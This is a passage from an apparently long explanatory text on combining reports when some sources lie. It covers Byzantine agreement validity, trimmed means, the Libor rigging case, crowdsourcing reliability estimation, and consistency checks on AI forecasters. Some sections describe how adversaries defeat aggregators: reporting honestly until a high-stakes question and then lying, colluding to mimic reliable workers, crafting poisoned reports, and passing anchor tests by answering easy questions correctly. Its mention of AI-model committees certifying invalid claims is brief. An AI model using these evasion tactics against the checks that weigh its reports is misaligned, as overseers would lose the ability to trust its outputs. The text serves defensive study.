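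- *Correct-proposal validity*: the answer is a value that at least one honest participant put in.
- *Median validity*: the answer is close to the median of the honest inputs.
- *Interval validity*: the answer is close to the k-th smallest honest input, for a k chosen in advance.

"Close" needs a definition. Jiang, Krishnamachari and colleagues (2018), in *SENATE*, a protocol for wireless devices, measure it in positions. Let f be the number of liars actually present, which is at most t, and let G[0], G[1] and so on be the honest inputs in increasing order. An answer x then has median validity if

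G[⌈(n − f)/2⌉ − 1 − t] ≤ x ≤ G[⌈(n − f)/2⌉ − 1 + t].

x is at most t places from the middle of the honest list. The protocol achieves this when n is at least 3f + 1.

Suppose a room has nine thermometers, with t = f = 2. The seven honest ones read 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 30 degrees, the last because it hangs above a radiator. Both liars report 45. The honest median is 20, and the honest readings within two places of it range from 18 to 22. For interval validity with k = 2, the target is the second-lowest honest reading, 18, and the honest readings within two places of it range from 17 to 20.

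| Answer | Weak | Strong | Correct-proposal | Median | Interval (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | allowed | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| 30 | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| 22 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| 20.5 | allowed | allowed | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| 17 | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out | allowed |

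Strong validity permits the liars' 45 as the answer because the honest readings differ. If all seven honest participants had read 20, strong validity would require the answer 20. Weak validity would still permit 45, because it applies only when nobody lies, and two of the nine participants are liars. Correct-proposal validity rules out 45 but permits the honest reading taken above the radiator. Median validity rules out that reading as well, and it is the most useful of the five conditions for measurements whose errors scatter around the truth.

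Weak validity requires very little of a protocol. If inputs are 0 or 1, the protocol may answer 1 in every situation except the one where every participant is honest and submits 0. Yet in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, Civit and colleagues proved that this guarantee, like every other nontrivial one, requires a number of messages that grows with the square of t.

Papers name these properties inconsistently. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, use "weak Validity" for the property that Civit and colleagues call strong validity. Georgiou, Piduguralla and Peri (2025), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory*, call it "Common Validity" and use "strong" for correct-proposal validity, as does *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026). The inconsistency doesn't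 matter when there are only two possible answers, because the two properties are then equivalent. If honest participants are split between "busy" and "idle", either answer is some honest participant's input, and if they aren't split, both properties require the answer they share.

Blockchains often use *external validity* instead, which requires the answer to pass a check that every participant can run, such as whether the right person signed a payment. For many questions, no such check exists. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers committees of AI models that must rely on judgement, and raises the possibility that they agree on an invalid claim and issue a well-formed certificate for it.

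### Why more possible answers help liars

Correct-proposal validity guarantees that the answer is some honest participant's input. It becomes harder to achieve as the number of possible answers, m, grows, because n must be greater than m times t.

The proof extends the argument about two halves. If n is at most mt, the participants can be divided into m groups of at most t members, with each group putting in a different one of the m values. Suppose everyone follows the protocol and it settles on one of these values. The group that put in that value has at most t members, so they could all be liars, in which case no honest participant put in the answer. The other participants can't rule this out, because they would have seen the same messages either way.

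If n is greater than mt, and all honest participants hold the same list of reports, the most common value on the list is a safe choice. The list has more than mt reports spread over m values, so the most common value must appear more than t times. The liars can't have supplied all of those reports, so at least one came from an honest participant.

A synchronous network of 20 participants with signatures can tolerate at most nine liars with two possible answers, four liars with four possible answers, and one liar with ten. With 20 or more possible answers, it can't tolerate any. Without signatures, n must also exceed 3t, so the limit with two possible answers is six. The derivation is consistent with *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993), which found that the number of processors that must stay correct depends on the number of values they choose from.

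In the calculations on blinding, having more possible answers had the opposite effect, because liars who didn't know the truth needed a larger share of the reports to make the reports useless. Those calculations assume that honest signals cluster on the true answer while false reports scatter. But correct-proposal validity has to hold even in the worst case, when the honest participants' proposals are scattered over all the answers and no value stands out.

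Measurements such as temperature have too many possible values for the guarantee to be achievable. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a compromise in which the participants agree either on an honest participant's input or on a symbol that means "no answer". Goren and colleagues object that this doesn't help a system that has to keep making progress, because participants who start with slightly different inputs may get "no answer" every time.

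### The chance of a genuine answer

A protocol that can't guarantee an honest input may still produce one with a certain probability. Goren and colleagues worked out the best achievable probability for *asynchronous* networks, where every message eventually arrives but no time limit ever applies, with n = 3t + 1. Apart from one exception, no protocol can guarantee an honest input with a probability above

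1 − f/(n − t),

where f is again the number of liars actually present. They also give a protocol that achieves this figure.

With n = 10 and t = f = 3, the bound is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 57%. To see why, suppose the network delays three of the seven honest participants. The others can't wait for them, because the three silent participants might be the liars. Seven reports remain, four honest and three false. If all seven differ and the liars have followed the protocol, there is no way to tell which are false. A protocol that chooses one of the seven at random picks an honest report with probability 4/7. A protocol that favours some reports over others does worse if the favoured ones come from liars.

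Both the delay and the lying lower the guaranteed probability of choosing an honest report. If all ten reports arrived on time and everyone held the same list, a random choice among them would be honest with probability 7/10. With as many liars as the protocol allows, the asynchronous bound falls towards one half as the group grows. With 100 participants and 33 liars, it is 34/67, or about 51%.

The exception is when enough participants start with the same value. Goren and colleagues count everyone's original input, before the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt. If at least 2t + 1 + f participants hold the most common value, the protocol can guarantee that the answer is one of the original inputs. With ten participants and t = 3, eight must hold that value if there is one liar (f = 1), and all ten must hold it if there are three.

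### From a common answer to a true one

A protocol that stays within these limits gives the honest participants a common answer. That answer is true only to the extent that the honest participants' inputs are true, and only if those inputs agree enough to outweigh the false ones.

The second condition is hard to meet in the radio sensor example. With 20 sensors, signatures and a synchronous network, a protocol can guarantee strong validity despite nine liars, but the guarantee applies only when all 11 honest sensors have the same signal. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 are right only 31% of the time. If one of them misreads a busy channel as idle and the liars all report "idle", the reports are tied at ten each. With six liars, a majority vote is correct even if three of the 14 honest sensors are wrong, so it gives the right answer about 96% of the time.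 A designer who expects noise should therefore plan for fewer liars than the theoretical limit.

In discussing reliable computers, Lamport and colleagues wrote that if an input device is faulty, their protocols can only ensure that all the processors use the same input, which may be meaningless. For an important input they recommended several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The processors need the extra radars to have some true readings, and an agreement protocol to ensure that they all use the same ones.

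Another approach relaxes agreement to gain accuracy. In *Proximal Byzantine Agreement*, Shadmon and Arden (2025) distinguish validity, which compares the answer with the honest inputs, from accuracy, which compares it with the true quantity. They assume that honest readings scatter around the truth according to a possibly unknown probability distribution, and assume nothing about the false ones.

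In this protocol, each participant that needs an answer collects the readings and examines every subset of a chosen size of at least 2t + 1. For each subset, it calculates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings in the subset. It estimates how likely that point is to be the true value given those readings, then keeps the point that scores highest. A subset that includes a reading far from the others tends to score badly. To get their readings into the winning subset, liars have to keep them close to the honest ones, which limits the damage they can do.

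Participants don't exchange their results afterwards, so they may end up with slightly different answers. The maximum difference depends on how widely the honest readings spread. More rounds of averaging would bring the answers closer together, but Shadmon and Arden avoid them because they would blur the original readings and reduce accuracy. The protocol needs at least 4t + 1 participants when messages may be delayed. In simulations with one liar and symmetric noise, it was about as accurate with five readings as an established protocol was with 13.

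Each answer comes with a margin of error, calculated from the readings received and the number of liars allowed for. The margin is useful because a controller may do better to take no action than to act on a very uncertain reading. But the margin is only certain to contain the geometric median of the honest readings. If every honest thermometer hangs above the same radiator, that median is wrong, and the true temperature may lie well outside the margin.

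## Medians, trimmed means and other rules that limit a liar's influence

When participants report numbers, such as temperatures, interest rates or probabilities, the aggregator usually takes an average. Some averages let a single false report move the result by any amount, while others limit the damage but don't eliminate it.

### Three averages and their breakdown points

The *mean* is the sum of the reports divided by their number, n. The *median* is the middle report when the reports are sorted, or halfway between the middle two if n is even. The *k-trimmed mean* is the mean of the reports that remain after the k lowest and k highest are discarded. It is the ordinary mean when k = 0 and the median when k is as large as possible. If the reports are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, the median is the majority vote.

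The *breakdown point* of an average is the smallest fraction of false reports that can move the answer without limit. For the mean it is 1/n. One thermometer in nine that reports a million degrees raises the mean by more than 100,000 degrees. For the k-trimmed mean it is (k + 1)/n, because the aggregator discards k reports at each end but has to keep the next one. With nine thermometers and k = 2, the breakdown point is three in nine. The median of nine withstands four false reports but not five, and in large groups its breakdown point approaches one half.

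If k is at least the number of liars, the trimmed mean falls within the range of the honest reports. A false report higher than every honest one can have only other false reports above it, so it is among the k highest, which the aggregator discards. The same applies to false reports lower than every honest one. But liars can still influence where in the honest range the result falls, and the breakdown point doesn't measure how much.

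### Lies inside the plausible range

Suppose seven honest forecasters estimate the probability that a rocket will launch on schedule. Their forecasts are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.669. Two liars then join them.

| Rule | Honest seven only | Both liars say 0.05 | Both say 0.58 | Both say 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.669 | 0.531 | 0.649 | 0.731 |
| 2-trimmed mean | 0.670 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
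| Median | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

When the liars say 0.05, trimming prevents most of the damage, but the trimmed mean is still 0.646 rather than 0.67. It is also 0.646 when they say 0.58, a plausible forecast. In both cases the lies fill the two places at the bottom that the aggregator discards, so the honest 0.60 and 0.62 stay in while the honest 0.71 and 0.74 are discarded at the top. This leaves the five lowest of the seven honest forecasts. Against the milder lie, the plain mean is slightly closer to the honest answer than the trimmed mean is.

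The possible damage now depends on how far apart the honest reports are. If the seven forecasts had been ten times closer together, the liars could have moved the trimmed mean only a tenth as far. A larger group doesn't help if the share of liars stays the same. If 20% of a large group lie by reporting low, and the honest reports follow a bell curve, the trimmed mean that discards 20% of reports at each end is too low by 0.42 standard deviations of the honest reports, and the median by 0.32.

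Liars can usually shift the median less, though not always. In the rocket example, the honest forecasts have a gap in the middle, between 0.66 and 0.70, and two liars who report high forecasts push the median all the way across it. When nobody lies and errors follow a bell curve, a median also needs about 57% more participants to be as precise as a mean.

### When trimming is the best rule

Sports officials have long dropped the highest and lowest judges' scores. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, asked whether any other rule would do better. In their model, each question has a yes-or-no answer, and each of n experts has a private signal about it. All honest experts' signals are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way, and the aggregator doesn't know how. A fraction β of the experts are informed liars who coordinate and see the honest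 experts' reports. The aggregator counts the yes reports and gives a probability that the answer is yes. Its *absolute loss* is the distance between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Guo and Kong judged rules by their *regret*, the aggregator's expected loss minus that of an imaginary aggregator who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the experts' errors are related. The best rule has the smallest worst-case regret. They did not use worst-case loss because every rule does badly if all the experts know nothing.

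A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how bad that case can be. Suppose five honest experts are each right 60% of the time. When the true answer is yes, either one or all five say yes, with equal probability. When it is no, either none or four say yes, again with equal probability. The imaginary rival knows this pattern and is never wrong. Now add one liar, who says no when the answer is yes, and yes when it is no. The number of yes reports is then one or five, equally often, whichever answer is true, so one liar in six makes the reports worthless. This is the same 17% at which informed liars defeat a majority when p = 0.6.

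When the share of liars is smaller, the best rule under absolute loss is the k-trimmed mean, with k equal to the number of liars. If 14 of 20 experts say yes and four of the 20 are liars, the aggregator discards four yeses and four noes. That leaves ten yeses and two noes, so its answer is 0.83, whereas the plain mean would be 0.70.

When the two answers are equally likely beforehand and signals are right with probability p in either case, Guo and Kong's formula for the worst-case regret simplifies to

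(1 − p) × [1 + β/(1 − 2β)].

At p = 0.8 the regret is 0.20 with no liars, 0.27 with 20% and 0.35 with 30%. It reaches 0.50 at 37.5%, which is no better than answering yes every time. The theorem stops applying at this point, which is again the limit 1 − 1/(2p) for informed liars. Beyond it, the best rule is to ignore the reports and always give the same answer.

The formula depends only on the share of liars, not the number of experts. Enlarging the group doesn't help as it does in Condorcet's theorem, because the experts' errors may be related in the worst possible way. Designers also have to estimate the share of liars, and Guo and Kong found that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimated number of liars.

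*Squared loss*, the square of the distance from the truth, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best rule is more cautious. With 20 experts, four liars, p = 0.8 and equally likely answers, its answer stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The regret that liars cause grows in proportion to β/(1 − 2β)² rather than β/(1 − 2β), so it rises more steeply as they approach half the group. The rule also requires more knowledge, because an aggregator that doesn't know how accurate the signals are can do no better, in the worst case, than repeat the probability it started with.

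When the aggregator must choose an answer and can't give a probability, the best rule in the worst case is to discard k reports for each possible answer and follow one of the remaining reports at random. For example, if k = 3 and there are ten reports for one answer, five for a second and two for a third, the aggregator keeps seven reports for the first, two for the second and none for the third. It then picks the first answer with probability 7/9 and the second with probability 2/9.

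### A test on image classifiers

Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image-recognition models that detected whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats. They trained each model on 20,000 pictures drawn at random from a set of 50,000, and the models were right roughly 85 to 90% of the time. They then added varying numbers of liars. Some always contradicted the honest majority, and others answered at random.

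Against liars who contradicted the majority, the rule designed for squared loss did best, but a simple majority vote was nearly as good. The majority vote and the random choice after trimming both had an accuracy of about 96%, compared with 98% for one model trained on all 50,000 pictures. The plain mean did well with few liars and badly with many. Against a few random answerers, it even beat the squared-loss rule, which was designed to guard against a kind of attack that these answerers did not make.

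The test provides little evidence about the worst case, because the models were so accurate that the honest majority was usually large enough to outvote the liars, and nobody had arranged the models' errors to do the most harm. The results do suggest that when sources are good and their errors are mostly independent, avoiding the plain mean matters more than choosing between a majority vote and a theoretically optimal rule.

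### Libor, a trimmed mean worth lying to

For decades, banks tied the interest on loans and mortgages to Libor, the London interbank offered rate. Every working day, a panel of large banks each submitted the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. Until February 2011, the panel for US dollars had 16 members. The calculation agent dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight, so the breakdown point was 5/16. Contracts worth about $400 trillion still depended on Libor in mid-2018, according to an estimate cited in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023).

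In June 2012 Britain's financial regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million over its Libor submissions. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) describes how Barclays traders, whose contracts gained or lost value with Libor, asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates to move them up or down. The regulator counted at least 173 such requests for dollar Libor between January 2005 and May 2009. It checked 111 requests against the rates Barclays submitted, and about 70% matched. One submitter's figures were on time, in the right form and plausible. He had moved them by one or two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and thought Barclays could still have borrowed at those rates.

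Some traders wanted a submission so extreme that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the average. A discarded submission still affects the average because it changes which others count. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, give an example from the Australian dollar panel, which had seven banks and dropped one submission at each end. If the lowest bank jumps to the top, its submission is still discarded, but the second-lowest bank, at 3.99%, now drops out and the formerly highest bank, at 4.03%, comes in. The average of the five remaining submissions rises by 0.04/5 percentage points, or 0.8 basis points.

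Eisl and colleagues repeated this calculation for every day from January 2005 to June 2012, changing the lowest submission to match the highest. On average, one bank could move three-month dollar Libor by 0.45 basis points, and three banks together could move it by 1.50. Even small movements were valuable. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point of movement.

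As with the rocket forecasts, dishonest reports could have more effect when the honest ones were further apart. Before July 2007 the banks' submissions were close together, and three banks could have moved the dollar rate by only 0.16 basis points. From then until June 2012, when submissions were further apart, they could have moved it by 2.15. Larger panels reduced the effect because each bank was a smaller share of the total. One bank could move the Australian dollar rate by 1.13 basis points, but Euribor, a similar euro rate with 43 panel banks, by only 0.17. Using the median would have reduced the effect by about a third.

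Lies of this size were hard to detect because the highest and lowest dollar submissions were only 12 basis points apart on average, and the banks' ranking often changed from one day to the next. Eisl and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove manipulation from the submissions alone. Investigators relied instead on emails and phone calls, which also revealed attempts at collusion. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* to the Royal Bank of Scotland lists at least 81 written requests from other panel banks and brokers to influence its submissions for yen Libor, though it is unclear whether the bank acted on them.

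A trimmed mean gives much less protection when most participants lie in the same direction. During the financial crisis, banks had a reason to submit low rates, because Libor's administrator published each bank's submission by name and a high rate suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it. Bonaldi estimated that if every bank had been honest, dollar Libor would have been at least 25 basis points higher on average after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, or $2,500 a year on a loan of $1 million. That is more than ten times the average effect of three colluding banks, although that average also covers calmer months. Bonaldi concluded that the wish to look creditworthy explained most of the misreporting.

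His estimate uses only the banks' submissions, so it depends on assumptions about what honest submissions would have looked like. In particular, he assumes that over many days all the panel banks faced the same average borrowing cost. Two independent measures of bank borrowing costs followed a similar pattern, which makes the estimate more credible.

Libor also raised the question of what counts as a lie when the honest answer is a range. In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries. Tom Hayes admitted asking for submissions that would help his trading, but said he had asked only for rates within the range at which the bank could really borrow. The court held that a submission was false only if it did not represent the submitter's genuine opinion, and that whether it did was for the jury to decide.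 It added that a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes on ample evidence. By October 2026 British courts had overturned eight rate-rigging convictions, according to the Arab News report *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar*.

Libor no longer exists. Its main replacement for US dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a median weighted by loan size, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by government bonds. Using actual loans is a larger change than using a median, because a bank can no longer influence the rate just by submitting a number. It would have to borrow or lend real money at a distorted price.

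### The participant who alone knows something

Rules that protect against extreme reports also discount people who have good reason to disagree. Suppose there are no liars, and an eighth honest forecaster joins the original seven. She is an engineer who has just found a cracked valve, and she puts the probability of an on-time launch at 0.05. The 2-trimmed mean of the eight forecasts is 0.66, the same as if she had said 0.60. The plain mean falls to 0.59, which is still far too high.

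No aggregation rule can solve this in general. Guo and Kong's favourable results assume that all honest experts know equally much. In an appendix, they drop that assumption and let experts report probabilities. One expert knows the answer for certain and reports 1 for yes or 0 for no, while the others know nothing and report 0.5. A single liar reports the opposite of the informed expert. The aggregator then always receives one 1, one 0 and a row of 0.5s, so it can do no better than answer 0.5, even with a million honest experts. The uninformed experts don't help because their reports give no evidence about which of the other two participants is lying. With m possible answers, this takes m − 1 liars, one for each wrong answer.

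Guo and Kong also prove a more general result for squared loss. If S is the largest change that k honest reports could make to the best possible answer, then with k liars the worst-case regret of the best rule is at most S². It is also at least αS²/4, where α is a lower bound on the probability of any possible set of honest reports. So if the reports of k honest experts should change the answer a great deal, k liars can do serious damage by imitating them. A rule that lets the engineer's report move the answer a long way also lets a liar move it that far by sending the same report.

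Some banks on the Libor panel may have been in the engineer's position. Early in the crisis, Barclays submitted higher rates than other banks and believed that the other banks' rates were too low. If Bonaldi is right that the published rate understated borrowing costs, the highest submissions were probably among the more accurate, yet the calculation agent discarded the top four every day. Journalists asked whether Barclays was in trouble, senior managers worried about the publicity, and the bank's submitters were told to lower their rates.

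## Using a track record to find liars and reverse their reports

A trimmed mean ignores who submitted each number. When the same participants answer many questions, the aggregator can also identify who tends to be wrong. It can then use the reports of inverting liars, which are as informative as honest ones once reversed. However, it is hard to identify these liars when nobody knows the true answers, and to be sure that they will keep lying.

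### What a liar's report is worth

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much a report reveals about the answer. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a report that is right with probability r carries 1 − h(r) bits, where h is the function in Shannon's formula for noisy channels. This amount is the same for r and 1 − r.

| How often the sensor lies | Report is right (perfect signal) | Information | Report is right (p = 0.9) | Information |
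|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 1 bit | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Four times in five | 20% | 0.28 bits | 26% | 0.17 bits |
| Always | 0% | 1 bit | 10% | 0.53 bits |

These figures assume that the aggregator knows how often the sensor lies. If it does, and the sources err independently, the best rule gives each source a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the probability that the source is right, and picks the answer with the larger total weight. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which outweighs two sources that are right 60% of the time (0.41 each). A source that is right half the time gets zero. A source that is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, so its "yes" adds 2.20 to the total for "no".

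*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the negative weights. A malicious source that realizes the aggregator is reversing its reports can start telling the truth, and the aggregator will then turn each true report into a false one. The paper recommends ignoring any source that is right less than half the time. This is safer, but it gives up the information in the last row of the table.

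### A guessing game between liars and an aggregator

How often to lie is therefore a strategic choice. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015), Abrardo, Barni and colleagues used simulations to find each side's best strategy. Twenty sensors report on a batch of four yes-or-no facts, and an honest sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The liars, who know no more than the honest sensors, flip each signal with a probability they choose in advance. The aggregator has to guess that probability, and the liars don't know its guess.

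For each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to the four questions, the aggregator calculates how probable the 80 reports would be, averaged over every possible set of liars. It then chooses the combination that makes the reports most probable. It doesn't expel any sensors, and if it assumes that liars always lie, it treats a sensor that contradicts the others on all four facts as evidence for the opposite of what that sensor reports.

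The table gives the share of facts that the aggregator gets wrong when it has guessed the lying rate correctly.

| Liars among the 20 sensors | They always lie | They toss coins | Best policy for the liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor lies with probability 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.08% | always lie |
| Exactly 6 | 0.0005% | 0.038% | toss coins |
| Exactly 8 | 0.29% | 0.12% | mix the two |
| Exactly 9 | 5.5% | 0.22% | always lie |

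The top row has six liars on average, the same number as the row below, yet constant lying does about 7,000 times as much damage in the top row. Each sensor's honesty there is a matter of chance, so the liars sometimes outnumber the honest sensors. This happens in 1.7% of batches, and the aggregator then reverses the wrong group and gets nearly every answer wrong. In another 3.1% there are ten of each, so it can only guess. Together, these cases account for about 3.3 percentage points of the 3.5% error rate. A longer record hardly helps, because it still doesn't show which group is honest. With batches of ten facts, the error rate was 3.3%. Coin-tossers do little harm in this version of the game because they contradict one another and so can't be mistaken for a group of honest sensors.

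When the aggregator knows that exactly six of the 20 sensors lie, a group of six that contradicts the other 14 must be the liars. The aggregator can then reverse their reports and use all 20 sensors. A majority vote of 20 honest sensors would be wrong about 0.0004% of the time, so the simulated error rate of 0.0005%, a single error in 200,000 facts, is close to the best possible. The liars do better by tossing coins, because that leaves the aggregator with only 14 useful sensors. If it knew which 14, it would be wrong about 0.010% of the time. With a track record of only four facts, some coin-tossers look honest by luck, which raises the error rate to 0.038%. With ten facts, it falls to 0.012%.

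With nine liars, the aggregator can still treat the smaller group as the liars, but it has trouble identifying which group is smaller. About one sensor in 20 misreads exactly two of the four facts, so its reports fit both groups equally well. If two of the 11 honest sensors do this and none of the liars do, the remaining sensors split nine against nine. If the aggregator then picks the wrong group, it gets most of the batch wrong, so constant lying becomes worthwhile again. With ten facts instead of four, the groups are easier to tell apart. The liars' best strategy is then to choose between constant lying and coin-tossing with about equal probability, and the error rate falls to 0.16%.

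With four facts and eight liars, no single policy is best for the liars. If the aggregator prepares for constant lying and they toss coins, it is wrong 1.9% of the time. If it prepares for coin-tossing and they always lie, it is wrong 0.73% of the time. The liars do best to choose between these policies at random, picking constant lying with probability 0.82 and coin-tossing otherwise, which gives an error rate of about 0.4%.

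Reversing reports also did much better than discarding them. With nine liars and four facts, a plain majority vote was wrong 27.9% of the time, an earlier method that removed suspected liars 18.6%, and the optimum rule 5.5%. But the optimum rule was given the exact number of liars and the error rate of honest sensors, and few real aggregators have either. Abrardo and colleagues also note that liars who could see the raw measurements would do more damage, because they could lie only about the facts most in doubt.

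### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

An aggregator without an answer key can still learn who is reliable by comparing participants with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, where observers make mistakes in recording a patient's responses and nobody knows the true ones. Researchers now use it mainly for *crowdsourcing*, in which many paid or volunteer workers label the same items.

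In the full model, each worker has a table giving the probability of each possible response for every true answer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each worker has a single probability of being right. This version is enough to illustrate the method with five workers and six questions.

| Worker | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
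|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| E | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

1. Take the majority answers as a first guess at the truth. For Q6 this is "yes", by three votes to two.
2. Grade each worker against those answers. A and C score 5 out of 6, B scores 6, and D and E score 1. Adding one right and one wrong answer to each record, so that a perfect score doesn't count as certainty, gives estimated accuracies of 0.75 for A and C, 0.875 for B, and 0.25 for D and E.
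3. Turn the accuracies into weights and vote again. A and C get 1.10, B gets 1.95, and D and E get −1.10. On Q6, the total for "yes" is 1.95 − 1.10 − 1.10 = −0.25, and the total for "no" is 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. The answer changes to "no".
4. Repeat until nothing changes. A and C now score 6 out of 6, B scores 5, and D and E score 0. Another vote gives the same answers, so the process stops.

D and E gave B's mistake a majority in the first vote. In the second, their reports helped to correct it, because five earlier disagreements had shown that they were usually wrong. (The actual algorithm keeps a probability for each answer instead of a firm yes or no. After one pass, it would put the chance of "no" on Q6 at 92%.)

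*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes a version for groups of liars. It first sorts workers into honest and adversarial, then combines the adversaries' reports into those of one artificial worker. A final round of estimation uses the reports of this worker and the honest ones, so the aggregator can still use any information in the lies.

### The mirror image

A second explanation fits the table above equally well. Suppose the true answers are the reverse of those the method found. Then D and E are always right, A and C are always wrong, and B is right once in six.

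The reports fit "most workers are honest and the answer is yes" as well as they fit "most workers lie and the answer is no". A worker who is right with probability r says "yes" with probability r when the answer is "yes", and so does a worker who is right with probability 1 − r when the answer is "no". Reversing every correct answer and replacing each accuracy r with 1 − r therefore changes nothing that the aggregator can observe. Asking more questions doesn't help, because their answers can be reversed in the same way.

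Breaking the tie requires something from outside the reports, usually an assumption that the majority is honest. The error bound in *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data with many imperfect sources, requires the sources' average accuracy to be above one half. In the example, the average is 0.57 under the first explanation and 0.43 under its mirror image, so this assumption selects the first. Many users make the same assumption without stating it. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes that the iteration commonly starts from a majority vote, which puts it close to the explanation in which the majority is honest.

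An anchor can break the tie without this assumption. If the aggregator knows that the answer to Q1 is "yes", that rules out the mirror image, and the other five answers follow. One anchor is enough here because the reports have narrowed the possibilities to two. In practice, an aggregator would want several, since even a good worker sometimes gets an easy question wrong. It may not need many, though. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), which doesn't assume that most workers are honest, the number of items the aggregator has to judge for itself doesn't grow with the number of workers.

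Anchors stop working if liars can recognize them. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) considers "crafty" adversaries who answer easy questions correctly and lie only about the hardest ones they can solve. Test questions tend to be ones whose answers are easy to establish, so these adversaries would pass many of them. On hard questions, their lies look like the errors of less skilled workers. Against simpler adversaries, the paper's method made the crowd more accurate than it would have been with no malicious workers, because someone who reliably avoids the right answer must know what it is.

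### Two ways round a track record

The most direct way to defeat a track record is to report honestly until the question that matters, then lie. Until that point, the participant has the same record as one who will always be honest, so no analysis of past reports can tell them apart. A better record also makes the eventual lie more effective. A source that has been right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.60, more than the combined 4.39 of two sources that have each been right 90% of the time. If the aggregator inverts a known liar's reports, the liar can mislead it by telling the truth once, as Bai and colleagues warned.

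A liar who waits to betray the system must report accurately in the meantime and know which question matters, and it loses its reputation when it lies. An aggregator can make this strategy harder by capping the weight of any one source and by hiding which questions have high stakes. Neither measure helps much if a single answer is worth more to the liar than its entire reputation.

Liars can also act in ways the worker model doesn't allow for. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that workers err independently, given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption debatable even for ordinary workers, and colluders can violate it on purpose.

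Suppose five honest workers are each right 70% of the time, and two colluders always give the same answer as each other, chosen at random. Two honest workers agree on only 58% of questions, while the colluders agree on all of them. The model cannot represent copying, so it can explain perfect agreement only by treating both colluders as always right or always wrong. Over many questions, "the colluders are always right and the other five are guessing" fits the reports better than the truth does, even though the honest workers outnumber the colluders five to two. Starting the algorithm from a majority vote may keep it from settling on this explanation.

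*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (*Mitigating Observation Biases* (2023)) added artificial colluders of this kind to real crowdsourcing datasets until malicious workers supplied half of the labels. A majority vote that corrected for which workers answer which tasks held up better than a plain majority vote, and its advantage was larger against colluders than against workers who answered at random. However, the added workers answered every task, which probably made them easier to discount than colluders who chose their tasks carefully.

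Attackers do better when they calculate which false reports will cause the most error. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied methods that estimate each worker's reliability and use it as a weight when combining numerical reports. The attacker in that study solves an optimization problem to choose all its workers' values together, aiming for the largest possible error on selected items. The weighting methods proved vulnerable because they were built for workers who differ in quality, and the attacker's workers have no fixed quality to estimate.

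### Why a coherent liar passes every logical test

An aggregator that has no known answers to check reports against can still test whether a participant's claims contradict one another. Forecasts are well suited to this test because probabilities must follow fixed rules. For example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1, and an event can't be less likely than another event that implies it.

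*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rules of this kind to forecasts by AI models. It measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. A set of forecasts failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the tests in which it forecast both an event and its opposite.

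Inconsistent models also tended to be inaccurate. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared error, so lower is better. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. Other checks predicted accuracy poorly. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for the event-and-opposite check was −0.36, so models with worse violations had a slight tendency to be more accurate.

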